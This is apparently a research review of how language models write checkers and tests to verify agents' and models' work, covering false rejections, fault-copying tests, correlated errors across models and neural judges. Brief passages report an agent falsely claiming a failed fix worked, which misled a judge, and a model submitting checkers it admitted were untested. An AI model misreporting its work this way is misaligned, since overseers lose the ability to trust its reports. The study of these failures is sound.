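The researchers built the candidates deliberately, many by altering a known solution, so the error rates could differ on work that agents produce in practice. They audited the benchmark's own checkers, then used them to confirm which candidates were correct.

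Two other studies suggest that the result depends on the setting. In *Veritas* (2026), which used another agent benchmark, generated checkers accepted only 30% to 52% of the reference solutions. The benchmark's official checkers mainly erred by accepting incorrect work.

*VeriCUA* (2026) reports more balanced results for agents that operate phone apps and desktop software. Across three environments, generated checkers accepted 72.5% to 84.8% of correct runs and wrongly accepted 16.9% to 25.9% of incorrect ones. In two of the environments, they were slightly better at accepting correct runs than at rejecting incorrect ones. So generated checkers are not always too strict, and on some tasks false acceptance is as serious a problem as false rejection.

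### Checkers that reject everything

Yin and colleagues examined detailed records for nine models in VerifierBench and found that 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from *all-reject* checkers, which returned FAIL on every candidate for their task, correct or incorrect. A TPR of 67% in these results is therefore much closer to a third of the checkers rejecting all the correct candidates than to every checker rejecting a third of them.

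The same pattern appeared when GPT-6 Astra wrote four new sets of checkers. In one set, 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything, causing 551 of the set's 587 false rejections. The whole set had a TPR of 64.0% and a TNR of 95.0%. The other 147 checkers worked well overall, with a TPR of about 97% and a TNR of about 92%.

A high TNR can therefore be misleading. A checker that rejects everything has a TNR of 100% on its task, so it raises the average without distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. For example, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the second-highest TNR of the 19 models on actions and final states, at 97.5%, but its checkers accepted only 7.5% of the correct candidates. Low rates of false acceptance on deceptive candidates can be misleading for the same reason.

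### A missing tool and a missing pair of headphones

Yin and colleagues read the code of selected checkers and the records of how the models had written them. They looked for *unjustified checks*, conditions that the task didn't impose and that ruled out valid solutions.

One task asked an agent to submit a bank customer's application for a credit card and record why the customer had wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra's checker contained an *allowlist*, a list of the tools that the agent was permitted to use. This simplified version has invented tool names:

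```python
allowed = {"get_account", "submit_application", "record_reason"}

def only_allowed_tools(calls):
    return all(name in allowed for name in calls)

calls = ["get_account", "get_dispute_history",
         "submit_application", "record_reason"]
print("PASS" if only_allowed_tools(calls) else "FAIL")
```

The program prints "FAIL" because `get_dispute_history` isn't on the list. The list was meant to stop an agent from making unrelated changes to a customer's account, which is reasonable. But looking up past disputes changes nothing, and the task allowed the tool. All nine correct candidates used it, and the checker rejected them all for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" (a change to the data) before running any of their actions.

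The other task concerned an online order. The customer wanted to remove three office items and keep the rest or, if that wasn't possible, have the order sent to a different address. GPT-6 Astra's checker tried to identify the right order by counting its office items, using a list of words. In simplified form:

```python
words = ["laptop", "computer", "monitor", "keyboard", "chair", "headset"]
order = ["mechanical keyboard", "headphones", "office chair",
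         "cycling helmet", "hiking boots"]

office = [item for item in order if any(w in item for w in words)]
print(len(office))
```

The program prints 2 because its word list includes "headset" but not "headphones". The checker required three office items, so it classified this as the wrong order and rejected all nine correct candidates. Two other checkers had the same omission.

Each of these omissions was enough to make the checker reject every correct candidate. This helps explain why false rejections are concentrated in a few checkers. The correct candidates for a task often share a feature, such as an order or a lookup, so a condition that rules out one may rule out all the others.

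Many unjustified checks restricted the form of a solution instead of testing its result. For a bug in Django, the web framework, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. The task didn't forbid such changes, and all four correct candidates made one. In another harness, the same model wrote a checker that protected the test files but allowed ordinary changes to the source code, and it accepted all four. Both checkers rejected all ten incorrect candidates, so the restriction on `__init__.py` didn't catch any additional errors.

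A checker can also reject correct work when its expected result doesn't come from actually running the task. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of earbuds. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange and saved the resulting state, and its checker compared candidates with that state. It accepted all nine correct candidates. In the common harness, the model wrote down the steps it expected the exchange to take but never managed to run them, and its checker accepted none of the nine. Both checkers rejected all eight incorrect candidates.

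### Why didn't the models' own tests reveal the mistakes?

While writing a checker, a model could test it on its own candidates, some meant to pass and others meant to fail. Yin and colleagues studied these self-tests for 16 checkers with unjustified checks, which GPT-6 Astra had written for 12 tasks.

For eight of the checkers, the self-tests gave the intended results but included no case that would expose the mistaken condition. For example, the model tested the Django checker with a correct change to `query.py`, fixed several technical problems and eventually got a PASS. It never tried a change to an `__init__.py` file. More tests on `query.py` would not have helped, because the checker already allowed changes there.

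Qwen3.7 Plus made a similar mistake with a tool for comparing DNA sequences. The tool had an optional setting for the type of mutation, with "insertion" as the documented default. If a candidate left the setting out, the checker treated it as empty and returned FAIL. Every correct self-test spelled out the setting, so they all passed, but the checker later rejected four of the nine correct candidates.

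Candidates meant to fail don't expose this kind of fault either. If an incorrect change to Django also edits an `__init__.py` file, the checker will reject it because of the file name. The model gets the expected FAIL, with no sign that the checker rejected the change for the wrong reason.

The other eight checkers, including those for the credit card and the office items, never returned a PASS on a correct self-test. In the credit-card task, the model's own correct candidate failed because the model had used up its allowed runs in the task environment. That candidate also left out the dispute lookup, so even a successful run would not have exposed the faulty allowlist. In all eight cases, the model wrote that it had not finished testing the checker on correct work, but submitted it anyway.

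On the 127 tasks that allowed runs, the model had a total of 20 per task for exploring the environment and testing the checker. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of tasks on which it exceeded this limit from 4 to 77 in the common harness. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, it used all 20 runs at high effort before writing any of the checker. The overall score hardly changed with higher effort, rising by 0.5 points in the common harness and falling by 1.3 in Claude Code.

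The researchers chose these 16 checkers to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split between the two patterns doesn't show how common each one is. They also identified the faulty conditions by reading the code and didn't rerun the checkers with those conditions removed.

### Why do models leave out acceptable answers?

The list of tools and the list of office words were both incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026; not the CodeT group) investigated this kind of omission by comparing a model's ability to judge whether an answer is acceptable with its ability to list every acceptable answer.

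In one experiment, models received 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". A model either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted the rule. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 score of 77% when judging single words but only 48% when listing them. It had the rule and the words both times, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

When smaller models from the same family instead wrote the rule as a Python function, and a computer applied it to the words, their F1 scores were 98% or higher. Asking for a rule instead of a list may therefore be the best way to avoid omissions. This works for double letters, but "office item" has no simple rule.

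A test suite also has to define a set of acceptable answers, which should include every program that does what the description asks. Chen and colleagues ran model-written suites on 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs for the HumanEval problems. Suites written by four Qwen2.5 models rejected 94% to 98% of the incorrect programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

Qwen2.5-14B wrote 164 test suites, and 115 of them rejected the benchmark's own solution because an assertion failed. Another 15 crashed, and only 34 accepted it. One problem was to write a function that separates groups of balanced parentheses, such as "()" and "(())". The description didn't cover unbalanced input, but the model's suite required the function to raise a `ValueError` for it. The benchmark's solution didn't do this, so it failed.

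The suites also tended to be either sound or badly wrong, as in VerifierBench. Those that accepted the benchmark's solution rejected at most about 5% of the other correct programs. That figure is somewhat too low, because Qwen models wrote both the programs and the suites. For suites by Qwen2.5-14B, the rejection rate rose from 1% to 6% on programs from other model families, which suggests that the suites partly depended on incidental features of Qwen's code.

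Most of these models are small and old, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Under the same conditions, stronger models did only slightly better. GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% of the correct programs and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's figure from 49% to 79% but did not clearly improve GPT-5.1's. Reasoning helped more consistently with the word lists, where it raised GPT-5.1's F1 score from 67% to 98%. Changing the wording of the request also helped. With the best of four prompts, Qwen2.5-14B's suites accepted 51% of the correct programs, up from 29%.

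Omissions are also hard to find by reading a checker. A reviewer can confirm that every tool on the allowlist belongs there, but the list gives no clue to a missing one. Chen and colleagues gave models lists of words with a certain meaning, after adding two wrong words or removing two right ones. Qwen2.5-14B found 86% of the added words but only 15% of the missing ones. The 72B model found 38% of the missing words, but it also suggested five or six additions to each list that was already complete. Some of those additions may have been valid, because the reference dictionary leaves out some synonyms.

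A repeat of the test used GPT-5.1 and double-letter rules, where every answer is certain and all the candidate words are visible. GPT-5.1 found 94% of the added words and 64% of the missing ones, but it often made the same kinds of changes to lists that needed none. Its rate of correct finds exceeded its rate of false alarms by about 30 percentage points for added words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

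Evidence of the same tendency in real use is weaker. In a system that generated school test questions, an automated evaluator attributed 316 answer-key errors to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. But when the evaluator rechecked open-ended questions it had rejected, it rejected them again only a quarter of the time, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

### Do tests written by people have the same fault?

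Tests written by people can be too strict as well. Developers wrote most of the tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to confirm one particular fix, not to accept every fix that works.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django. Someone reported that a date-selection form crashed when a user entered a very large year. The report didn't specify what the form should return instead, but the test required the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the values the user had entered, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

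They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for tests that went beyond the task description, and flagged a task only if both models found a problem. On tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the rest. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On average, 31% of the 30 leading agent submissions solved a flagged task in SWE-bench Verified, while 88% solved an unflagged one.

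A task can be hard without its tests being unfair, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed. This is an upper limit on the share that were correct, because a looser test can let through incorrect work. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected had missed a case related to the reported bug.

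## What happens when one model writes both the answer and its tests?

A test can't reveal an error that it repeats. Suppose a model has written the faulty `best_run`, which returns 0 for any list of negative numbers, and then writes this test for it:

```python
assert best_run([-3, -1, -2]) == 0
```

The test is toxic because the faulty program passes it and a corrected one would fail it. If the model took the 0 from its own code, the cause is *copying*.

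The cause can also be a *shared misreading*, in which the model writing the tests has never seen the program but misunderstands the task description in the same way the program's author did. Hiding the program from the tester prevents copying but not shared misreadings.

A hypothetical example shows how much either cause can matter. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, correct answers always pass, and the tests catch every wrong answer unless they repeat its error. If the tests repeat the error for 10% of the wrong answers, 2% of all answers are wrong but pass, and a passing answer is correct about 98% of the time. If they repeat it for 70% of the wrong answers, 14% of all answers are wrong but pass, and a passing answer is correct only about 85% of the time, which is little better than the 80% the user would get without tests.

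### Does seeing faulty code make the tests worse?

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of copying with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models first wrote ten programs for each problem in HumanEval Plus, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The researchers kept programs that ran normally but gave at least one wrong output. To make the faults hard to catch, they discarded any program that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests and, for each problem, chose the one that failed the fewest.

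The models then wrote tests for these programs in four ways. In three, the model started a new session and was given only the task description, only the code, or both. In the fourth, the researchers asked for tests later in the same conversation as the program, as often happens when someone works with a coding assistant. They made the chosen faulty program the model's earlier reply, so that all four methods were tested on the same faults. The models could repair tests that didn't compile, but they weren't allowed to change an assertion just because the program failed it. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's solution.

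Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while those written after the faulty code detected about 14%. All five models did worse in the shared conversation, by 8 percentage points (Llama 3.3) to 18 (GPT-4.1 mini).

A new session didn't help if it included the code. Fault detection was 13 points lower, on average, when models saw both the description and the code than when they saw only the description. Once a model had the code, adding the description improved detection by about 2 points, which could be chance. The models seem to have inferred the program's intended behavior from the code rather than the description.

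The researchers also tried three prompts meant to make the model analyse the code it was shown more thoroughly. The prompts told it to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check and correct its own tests. Detection was still 13 to 16 points lower than when the model saw only the description.

Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set caught more faults. Line coverage was above 95% for every model, both with the description alone and in the shared conversation.

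In a third comparison, the researchers counted how often a test's input made the faulty program and the benchmark's solution behave differently, regardless of what the test asserted. Tests written from the description often revealed such differences less frequently than the other tests. Models that had seen the code were apparently good at finding inputs that exposed the fault, but then wrote the wrong expected result. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect the assertions too, although they didn't check them directly.

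The researchers removed information from MBPP descriptions in three different ways. Tests written from these weaker descriptions still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written with the code in view, even though the code might be expected to help more when the description is vague.

Even so, the independent tests missed about three-quarters of the faults. Some misses may come from shared misreadings, and others from tests that never tried a revealing input. The study can't separate these causes. Tests would catch a larger share of ordinary faults, since this selection left out the easy ones. But developers want extra tests to catch the faults that most existing tests miss.

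### What happens with real bugs?

The faults in that study came from short exercises. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used real bugs from open-source Java projects. Their dataset has 318 methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version, and is the same one they used to study coverage and mutation scores. They had 11 models write tests from one version or the other, then ran every test on both. They call a test *misguided* if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and *effective* if it does the opposite.

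One Java method compares two pieces of text and should treat them as equal if their characters match, even when they are stored in different kinds of object. The buggy version returned false whenever the kinds differed. A model that saw this version wrote a test that required it to return false.

When the models saw the buggy code, they wrote more misguided tests, which protected the bug (3.84%), than effective tests, which exposed it (2.98%). When they saw the fixed code, 0.46% of tests were misguided and 8.51% were effective. All four percentages are small because most tests don't touch the bug. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed version.

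Better models may not solve this, because a model that is good at working out what code does will also be good at it when the code is wrong. Models that wrote a larger share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code (correlation 0.72). Models that reasoned before answering wrote more misguided tests (4.6%) than models that didn't (2.9%).

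As a remedy, the researchers have a model read the method and write a short description of what it is meant to do. The model then writes tests from that description without seeing the code. In a stronger version, the model looks for logical mistakes and missing safeguards before it writes the description.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
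| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, after a search for faults | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Fixed code (not available in practice) | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Adding a description while leaving the code visible changed almost nothing, which agrees with what Konstantinou and colleagues found. Asking the model to search for faults and then write tests with the code still visible didn't help either. Removing the code without replacing it reduced the number of misguided tests, but many of the rest were guesses that neither version passed. With the stronger remedy, the models caught the bug in 87 of the 318 methods on average, up from 45.

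The remedy raised the share of tests that failed on both versions from about 16% to 18%, probably because a model told to look for mistakes sometimes "corrects" behaviour that was right. It also requires an extra request to the model. On code without a bug, false alarms rose only from 37.5% to 39.0% of tests, and coverage improved slightly.

A description can also preserve the bug. Two people read all the descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus and found that 15% of Gemini's and 21% of Qwen's did so. Half of Gemini's bug-preserving descriptions led to at least one misguided test, compared with 7% of its other descriptions. Even when Gemini described the right behaviour, which it did for 198 methods, its tests caught the bug in only 80 of them.

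### What if a toxic test stays in the project?

Many tools for generating tests keep a test only if the current program passes it. This makes sense for *regression tests*, which check whether a later change has broken something that used to work. But if the program is faulty, this rule discards the tests that reveal the fault and keeps any that treat the faulty behavior as correct.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed model-written tests over time. They planted faults in 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, choosing faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change and had up to six turns to revise a test until the program passed it. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.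 Existing tools would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault, because the faulty program failed them.

After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. When a developer fixes such a fault, the test will fail, making the correct fix look like a mistake. The developer then has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong, perhaps when no one remembers why the test is there.

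### Would a different author make the same mistake?

Even if the model can't see the code when it writes the tests, it can misread the task the same way both times. Having someone else write the tests solves this only if the two authors tend to make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after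 the researchers accounted for those similarities.

The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of an exam question. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. This makes little difference for testing, because when the author and the tester make the same mistake, the tests accept a wrong answer whatever the cause.

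Programs show a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. The researchers removed programs that failed basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, where a test is most needed, 72% did.

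They also had five programs vote on each output. Voting gave 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, but only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Using more than one model therefore gives some independence. Changing the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

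Human programmers have the same problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two programs will fail together on one input in a million.

The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, which involved a lot of geometry. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it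 passed 200 random tests.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on only about 126.

Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that these faults arose because the students found the same parts of the problem hard, not because of the specification. A student who believed that the angle had to be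 zero would also have written a test that required it to be zero.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, which covered only one problem, they concluded that N-version programming was less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that the method was useless.

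Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. It used the same specification, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance.

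Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three failed on 131. Authors who share some mistakes can therefore still catch many of each other's errors. But when a majority shares an error, it will outvote the program that is right, as with the agreement voting described earlier.

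### What does separating the author from the tester fix?

Textbooks have long advised programmers not to test their own work, and standards for critical software require independent checks. A developer using a language model can separate writing code from testing it by starting a fresh conversation, using a different model, or hiding the code from the model that writes the tests, and each method protects against different errors.

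Writing tests in a fresh context helps catch oversights. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small Python services, five times each, and write tests for them. The same model then wrote more tests in a new conversation, first from the specification alone and then after reading the code. On 46 planted faults, the builder's own tests caught 85.1% and the fresh tests caught 95.4%.

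One service used a key to prevent duplicate payments, and the key had to be tied to the user rather than to a login session. The builder implemented this correctly every time but never tested it. As a result, all of the builder's tests missed a planted fault that tied the key to the session, while the fresh tests sometimes caught it.

All of the builder's programs were correct, so there were no mistakes for the tests to copy and no misreading for them to share. The study therefore shows only that a fresh context finds things the builder didn't think to test, not that it prevents copying. The results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that it won't prevent copying if the new conversation includes faulty code.

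Hiding the code from the tester prevents copying, as long as the tester has a description that doesn't come from the code. If a model has to reconstruct the description from a faulty program, some of the faults will carry over. Hiding the code also has a drawback, because a tester who can read a program can aim tests at its particular branches. In Sion and April's study, tests written only from the specification caught 90.6% of the planted faults, while tests written with the code in view caught 93.7%. The code in that study was correct, though, and a developer who needs tests usually doesn't know whether the code is correct. Sion and April's solution is for the tester to write tests from the specification first, then see the code and add new tests without changing the earlier ones.

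Using a *different model* to write the tests is the only one of these measures aimed at shared misreadings, and its benefit is uncertain. Programs from different models fail together less often than programs from the same model, but still more often than chance. The second model may also be a worse tester. When GPT-5.5 took over the testing from Claude Sonnet 5.5, its tests caught 85.1% of the planted faults, no better than the builder's own tests. On one service, both models missed the same fault in every run. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so these results are weak evidence about whether changing models helps in general.

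Adding testers also makes it more likely that a correct program is rejected. Fewer than 1% of the fresh Claude tests wrongly failed the reference program, but there were many tests for each service, so requiring all of them to pass would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs.

None of these measures can supply information missing from the description, but a tester who hasn't seen the code may at least notice the gap. Sion and April deliberately left some points open in one specification, such as whether a case-insensitive search should also ignore case in letters outside the English alphabet. Claude asked about this in 7 of 10 runs when it began testing from the specification alone. It never asked when it had the code from the start, probably because the code already contained an answer. GPT-5.5 didn't ask either, even though it also began without the code.

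## Are generated tests more reliable than a model's own verdict?

The evidence so far favours generated tests over a model's verdict on short programs, and coded checks on desktop tasks. On repairs to large codebases, the best recent neural judges have done better than generated tests. Asking a model whether an answer is correct takes less setup, because no code has to run, and the verdict can cover faults that no test checks for. However, the model can misread the code or be misled by an inaccurate comment. Combining tests with a model's verdict usually works better than using either alone.

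### What makes a comparison fair?

Generated tests and model verdicts should both examine the same candidates, since subtle errors are harder to catch than crude ones. Both methods should also use the same model and a similar amount of computing. If a strong model writes the tests and a weak one gives the verdicts, the result mostly reflects the difference between the models.

A comparison also needs to report how often each method accepts incorrect candidates and how often it rejects correct ones, because overall accuracy can mislead. If 90 of 100 candidates are correct, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 incorrect ones.

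Many studies measure only selection, meaning how often a method picks a correct candidate from several for each problem. To interpret that score, readers need to know how often a random pick would be correct and how often at least one candidate is correct, which is the score a perfect selector would get.

How well a method selects among candidates doesn't show how far to trust its verdict on a single answer, because it can give every candidate a high score and still rank the right one first. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural judges that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But one judge was 9.5 points more likely than the other to score a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one, and its scores matched the real chance of success about three times as closely.

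### The early case against self-checking

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a model could improve its answers by criticising them, based on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Huang and others (2023) tested two rounds of self-correction on school mathematics, commonsense questions and questions that require several facts. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, cite that work among the studies that found brittle improvements at best. They add that some of the improvement came from information that the first prompt could have included.

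Their own experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4 on three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. In the planning problems, the solver finds a series of permitted moves to rearrange some blocks.

These problems can be hard to solve, but a computer can check a proposed solution easily. For graph colouring, the main check takes one line:

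```python
def valid_colouring(edges, colour):
    return all(colour[a] != colour[b] for a, b in edges)
```

In one arrangement, GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a program like the one above did the checking. Self-checking made the results worse on most of the problems, largely because GPT-4 rejected many of its valid solutions. The exact programs improved the results on all of them. Detailed feedback added little, as most of the benefit remained when the researchers just repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer.

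This is strong evidence for using an exact checker when one exists, but weaker evidence for generated tests, because GPT-4 didn't write the checkers. The researchers wrote the one for graph colouring and used existing software for the others. When a model writes its own test for an ordinary programming task, there is no guarantee that the test is correct. Today's models are also much better at judging than GPT-4 was.

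### When does a second opinion help?

Lu and colleagues studied neural judges on a larger scale, with 37 models and nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. They didn't include programming tasks or generated tests, but their results explain when a neural verdict is likely to be useful.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from being checked by another model in the same family, and most from being checked by a model in a different family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more often it accepted wrong answers. A generated test can fail in a similar way when it repeats the program's mistake.

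Stronger models were not better at checking themselves. Training models to reason improved their answers and made them better at judging answers from other model families, but it also made them more likely to accept their own errors. One explanation is that these models already correct the mistakes they can see while solving a problem, so they gain little from checking again. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

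Judges also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. For some of the problems on which judges helped most, such as Sudoku, a short program can check the answer exactly and is the better choice.

### Short programs and contest problems

*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compared generated tests with *reward models*, neural judges trained to give an answer a numerical score. The researchers had GPT-4o write programs, some deliberately faulty, for problems in the stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP. For each problem, they chose five programs of varying quality and ranked them by the share of trusted tests each passed.

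Each method then ranked the same programs. The generated-test method ranked them by how many of its ten tests each one passed. The table shows how often each method put the best program first and the worst one last.

| Method | HumanEval, best first | HumanEval, worst last | MBPP, best first | MBPP, worst last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2% | 84.0% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
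| Reward model AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4% | 53.5% | 74.9% | 39.2% |
| Reward model Nemotron4-340B | 76.2% | 59.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |

The best tests, written by o3-mini, beat the best reward model at finding the best program by 11 points on HumanEval and 5 on MBPP. But o3-mini reasons before it answers, while the reward models only produce a score, and the comparison doesn't include o3-mini's own verdict on the programs. When both methods used 32-billion-parameter models, the tests did slightly better on HumanEval and the reward model did clearly better on MBPP.

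The generated tests were far better than the model's own verdict at identifying the worst program. Some of that advantage comes from the way the researchers defined quality. They ranked a program that fails half the trusted tests above one that fails them all, and a method that counts passes on other tests will naturally produce a similar order. That ranking doesn't help a user who needs a correct program, since both programs are wrong.

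More tests helped the stronger models most. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote 25 tests instead of ten, its success rate at finding the best HumanEval program rose from 83.8% to 91.6%. On MBPP, the rate levelled off at about 80%.

Tests from a weak model can be worse than no tests. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote several programs for each MBPP problem and ranked them with its own tests. Even after voting on the expected results, it solved fewer problems than it did without selection.

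Neural judges also struggle with hard problems. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest tasks. Each pair had one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The tasks were to write a program, repair one, or supply the expected result for a test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge, averaging 82.1%. Models that reasoned at length did much better than those that didn't. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 79.9%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.1%, not far above chance. On the items classed as hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62% to 69%, depending on the task. Scores on these items are low partly because the researchers classed items as hard when few strong judges got them right.

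The verdicts also depended on the order of the two answers, which has no bearing on correctness. For some judges, swapping the order changed accuracy by up to 14%. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, but the judges then gave both answers the same score in about half the pairs, because they used a five-point scale.

Which model wrote the programs made an even larger difference. In a separate test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one for the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42.5% when it had written them itself. Claude 4 Sonnet showed a similar drop, from 73.5% to 44.3%, so a likelier explanation than bias towards its own work is that Gemini's mistakes were harder to spot. A judge's record on one model's programs may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a stronger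 model's programs.

The advantage of a test comes from running it, so asking a judge only to write tests first doesn't solve the problem. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026), Moon, Hwang and colleagues found that judges of code remained biased even when they wrote test cases before giving a score.

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a comparison from the 2026 ICLR conference, found that generated tests and a model's own prediction of correctness both performed poorly on harder problems. Combining the two consistently worked better than using either alone. A model also wrote more accurate and varied tests when it could see the earlier ones as it wrote each new one than when it wrote each independently.

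### Why did two weak methods work well together?

A repair to a large software project is harder to test than a short function, because the tester has to find the relevant code, set up the objects it needs and reproduce the reported fault before checking the repair.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Their coding agent made 26 attempts at each issue. One method chose among the patches by running tests. The other used a neural judge, trained on earlier successes and failures, that read the record of each attempt and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

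| Method of choosing a patch | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No choice, one attempt | 34.4% |
| Trained neural judge | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect selector | 64.4% |

The difference between the tests and the judge is less than one percentage point, or about five issues, which is too small to show which is better. The model that wrote the tests was also larger, with 32 billion parameters to the judge's 14 billion. Combining the two methods produced a clear improvement of more than 7 points over the better one alone.

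For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the leading correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed even before the repair, so they hadn't reproduced the fault. Others failed on the correct repair, mainly because the test code contained errors. When two patches pass the same number of tests, that count can't be used to choose between them.

Toxic tests were rare overall, but on a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests. That can be enough to change which patch is chosen when only a few other tests distinguish the patches.

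The judge had a different weakness because the record it read included the agent's comments on its own work, which were sometimes wrong. In one failed attempt, the agent said that its fix worked, and the judge gave particular weight to that passage before accepting the patch. Jain and colleagues also trained judges on less information. The share of issues solved fell from 42.8% to 41.4% without the agent's comments, and to 37.6% with only the final patch.

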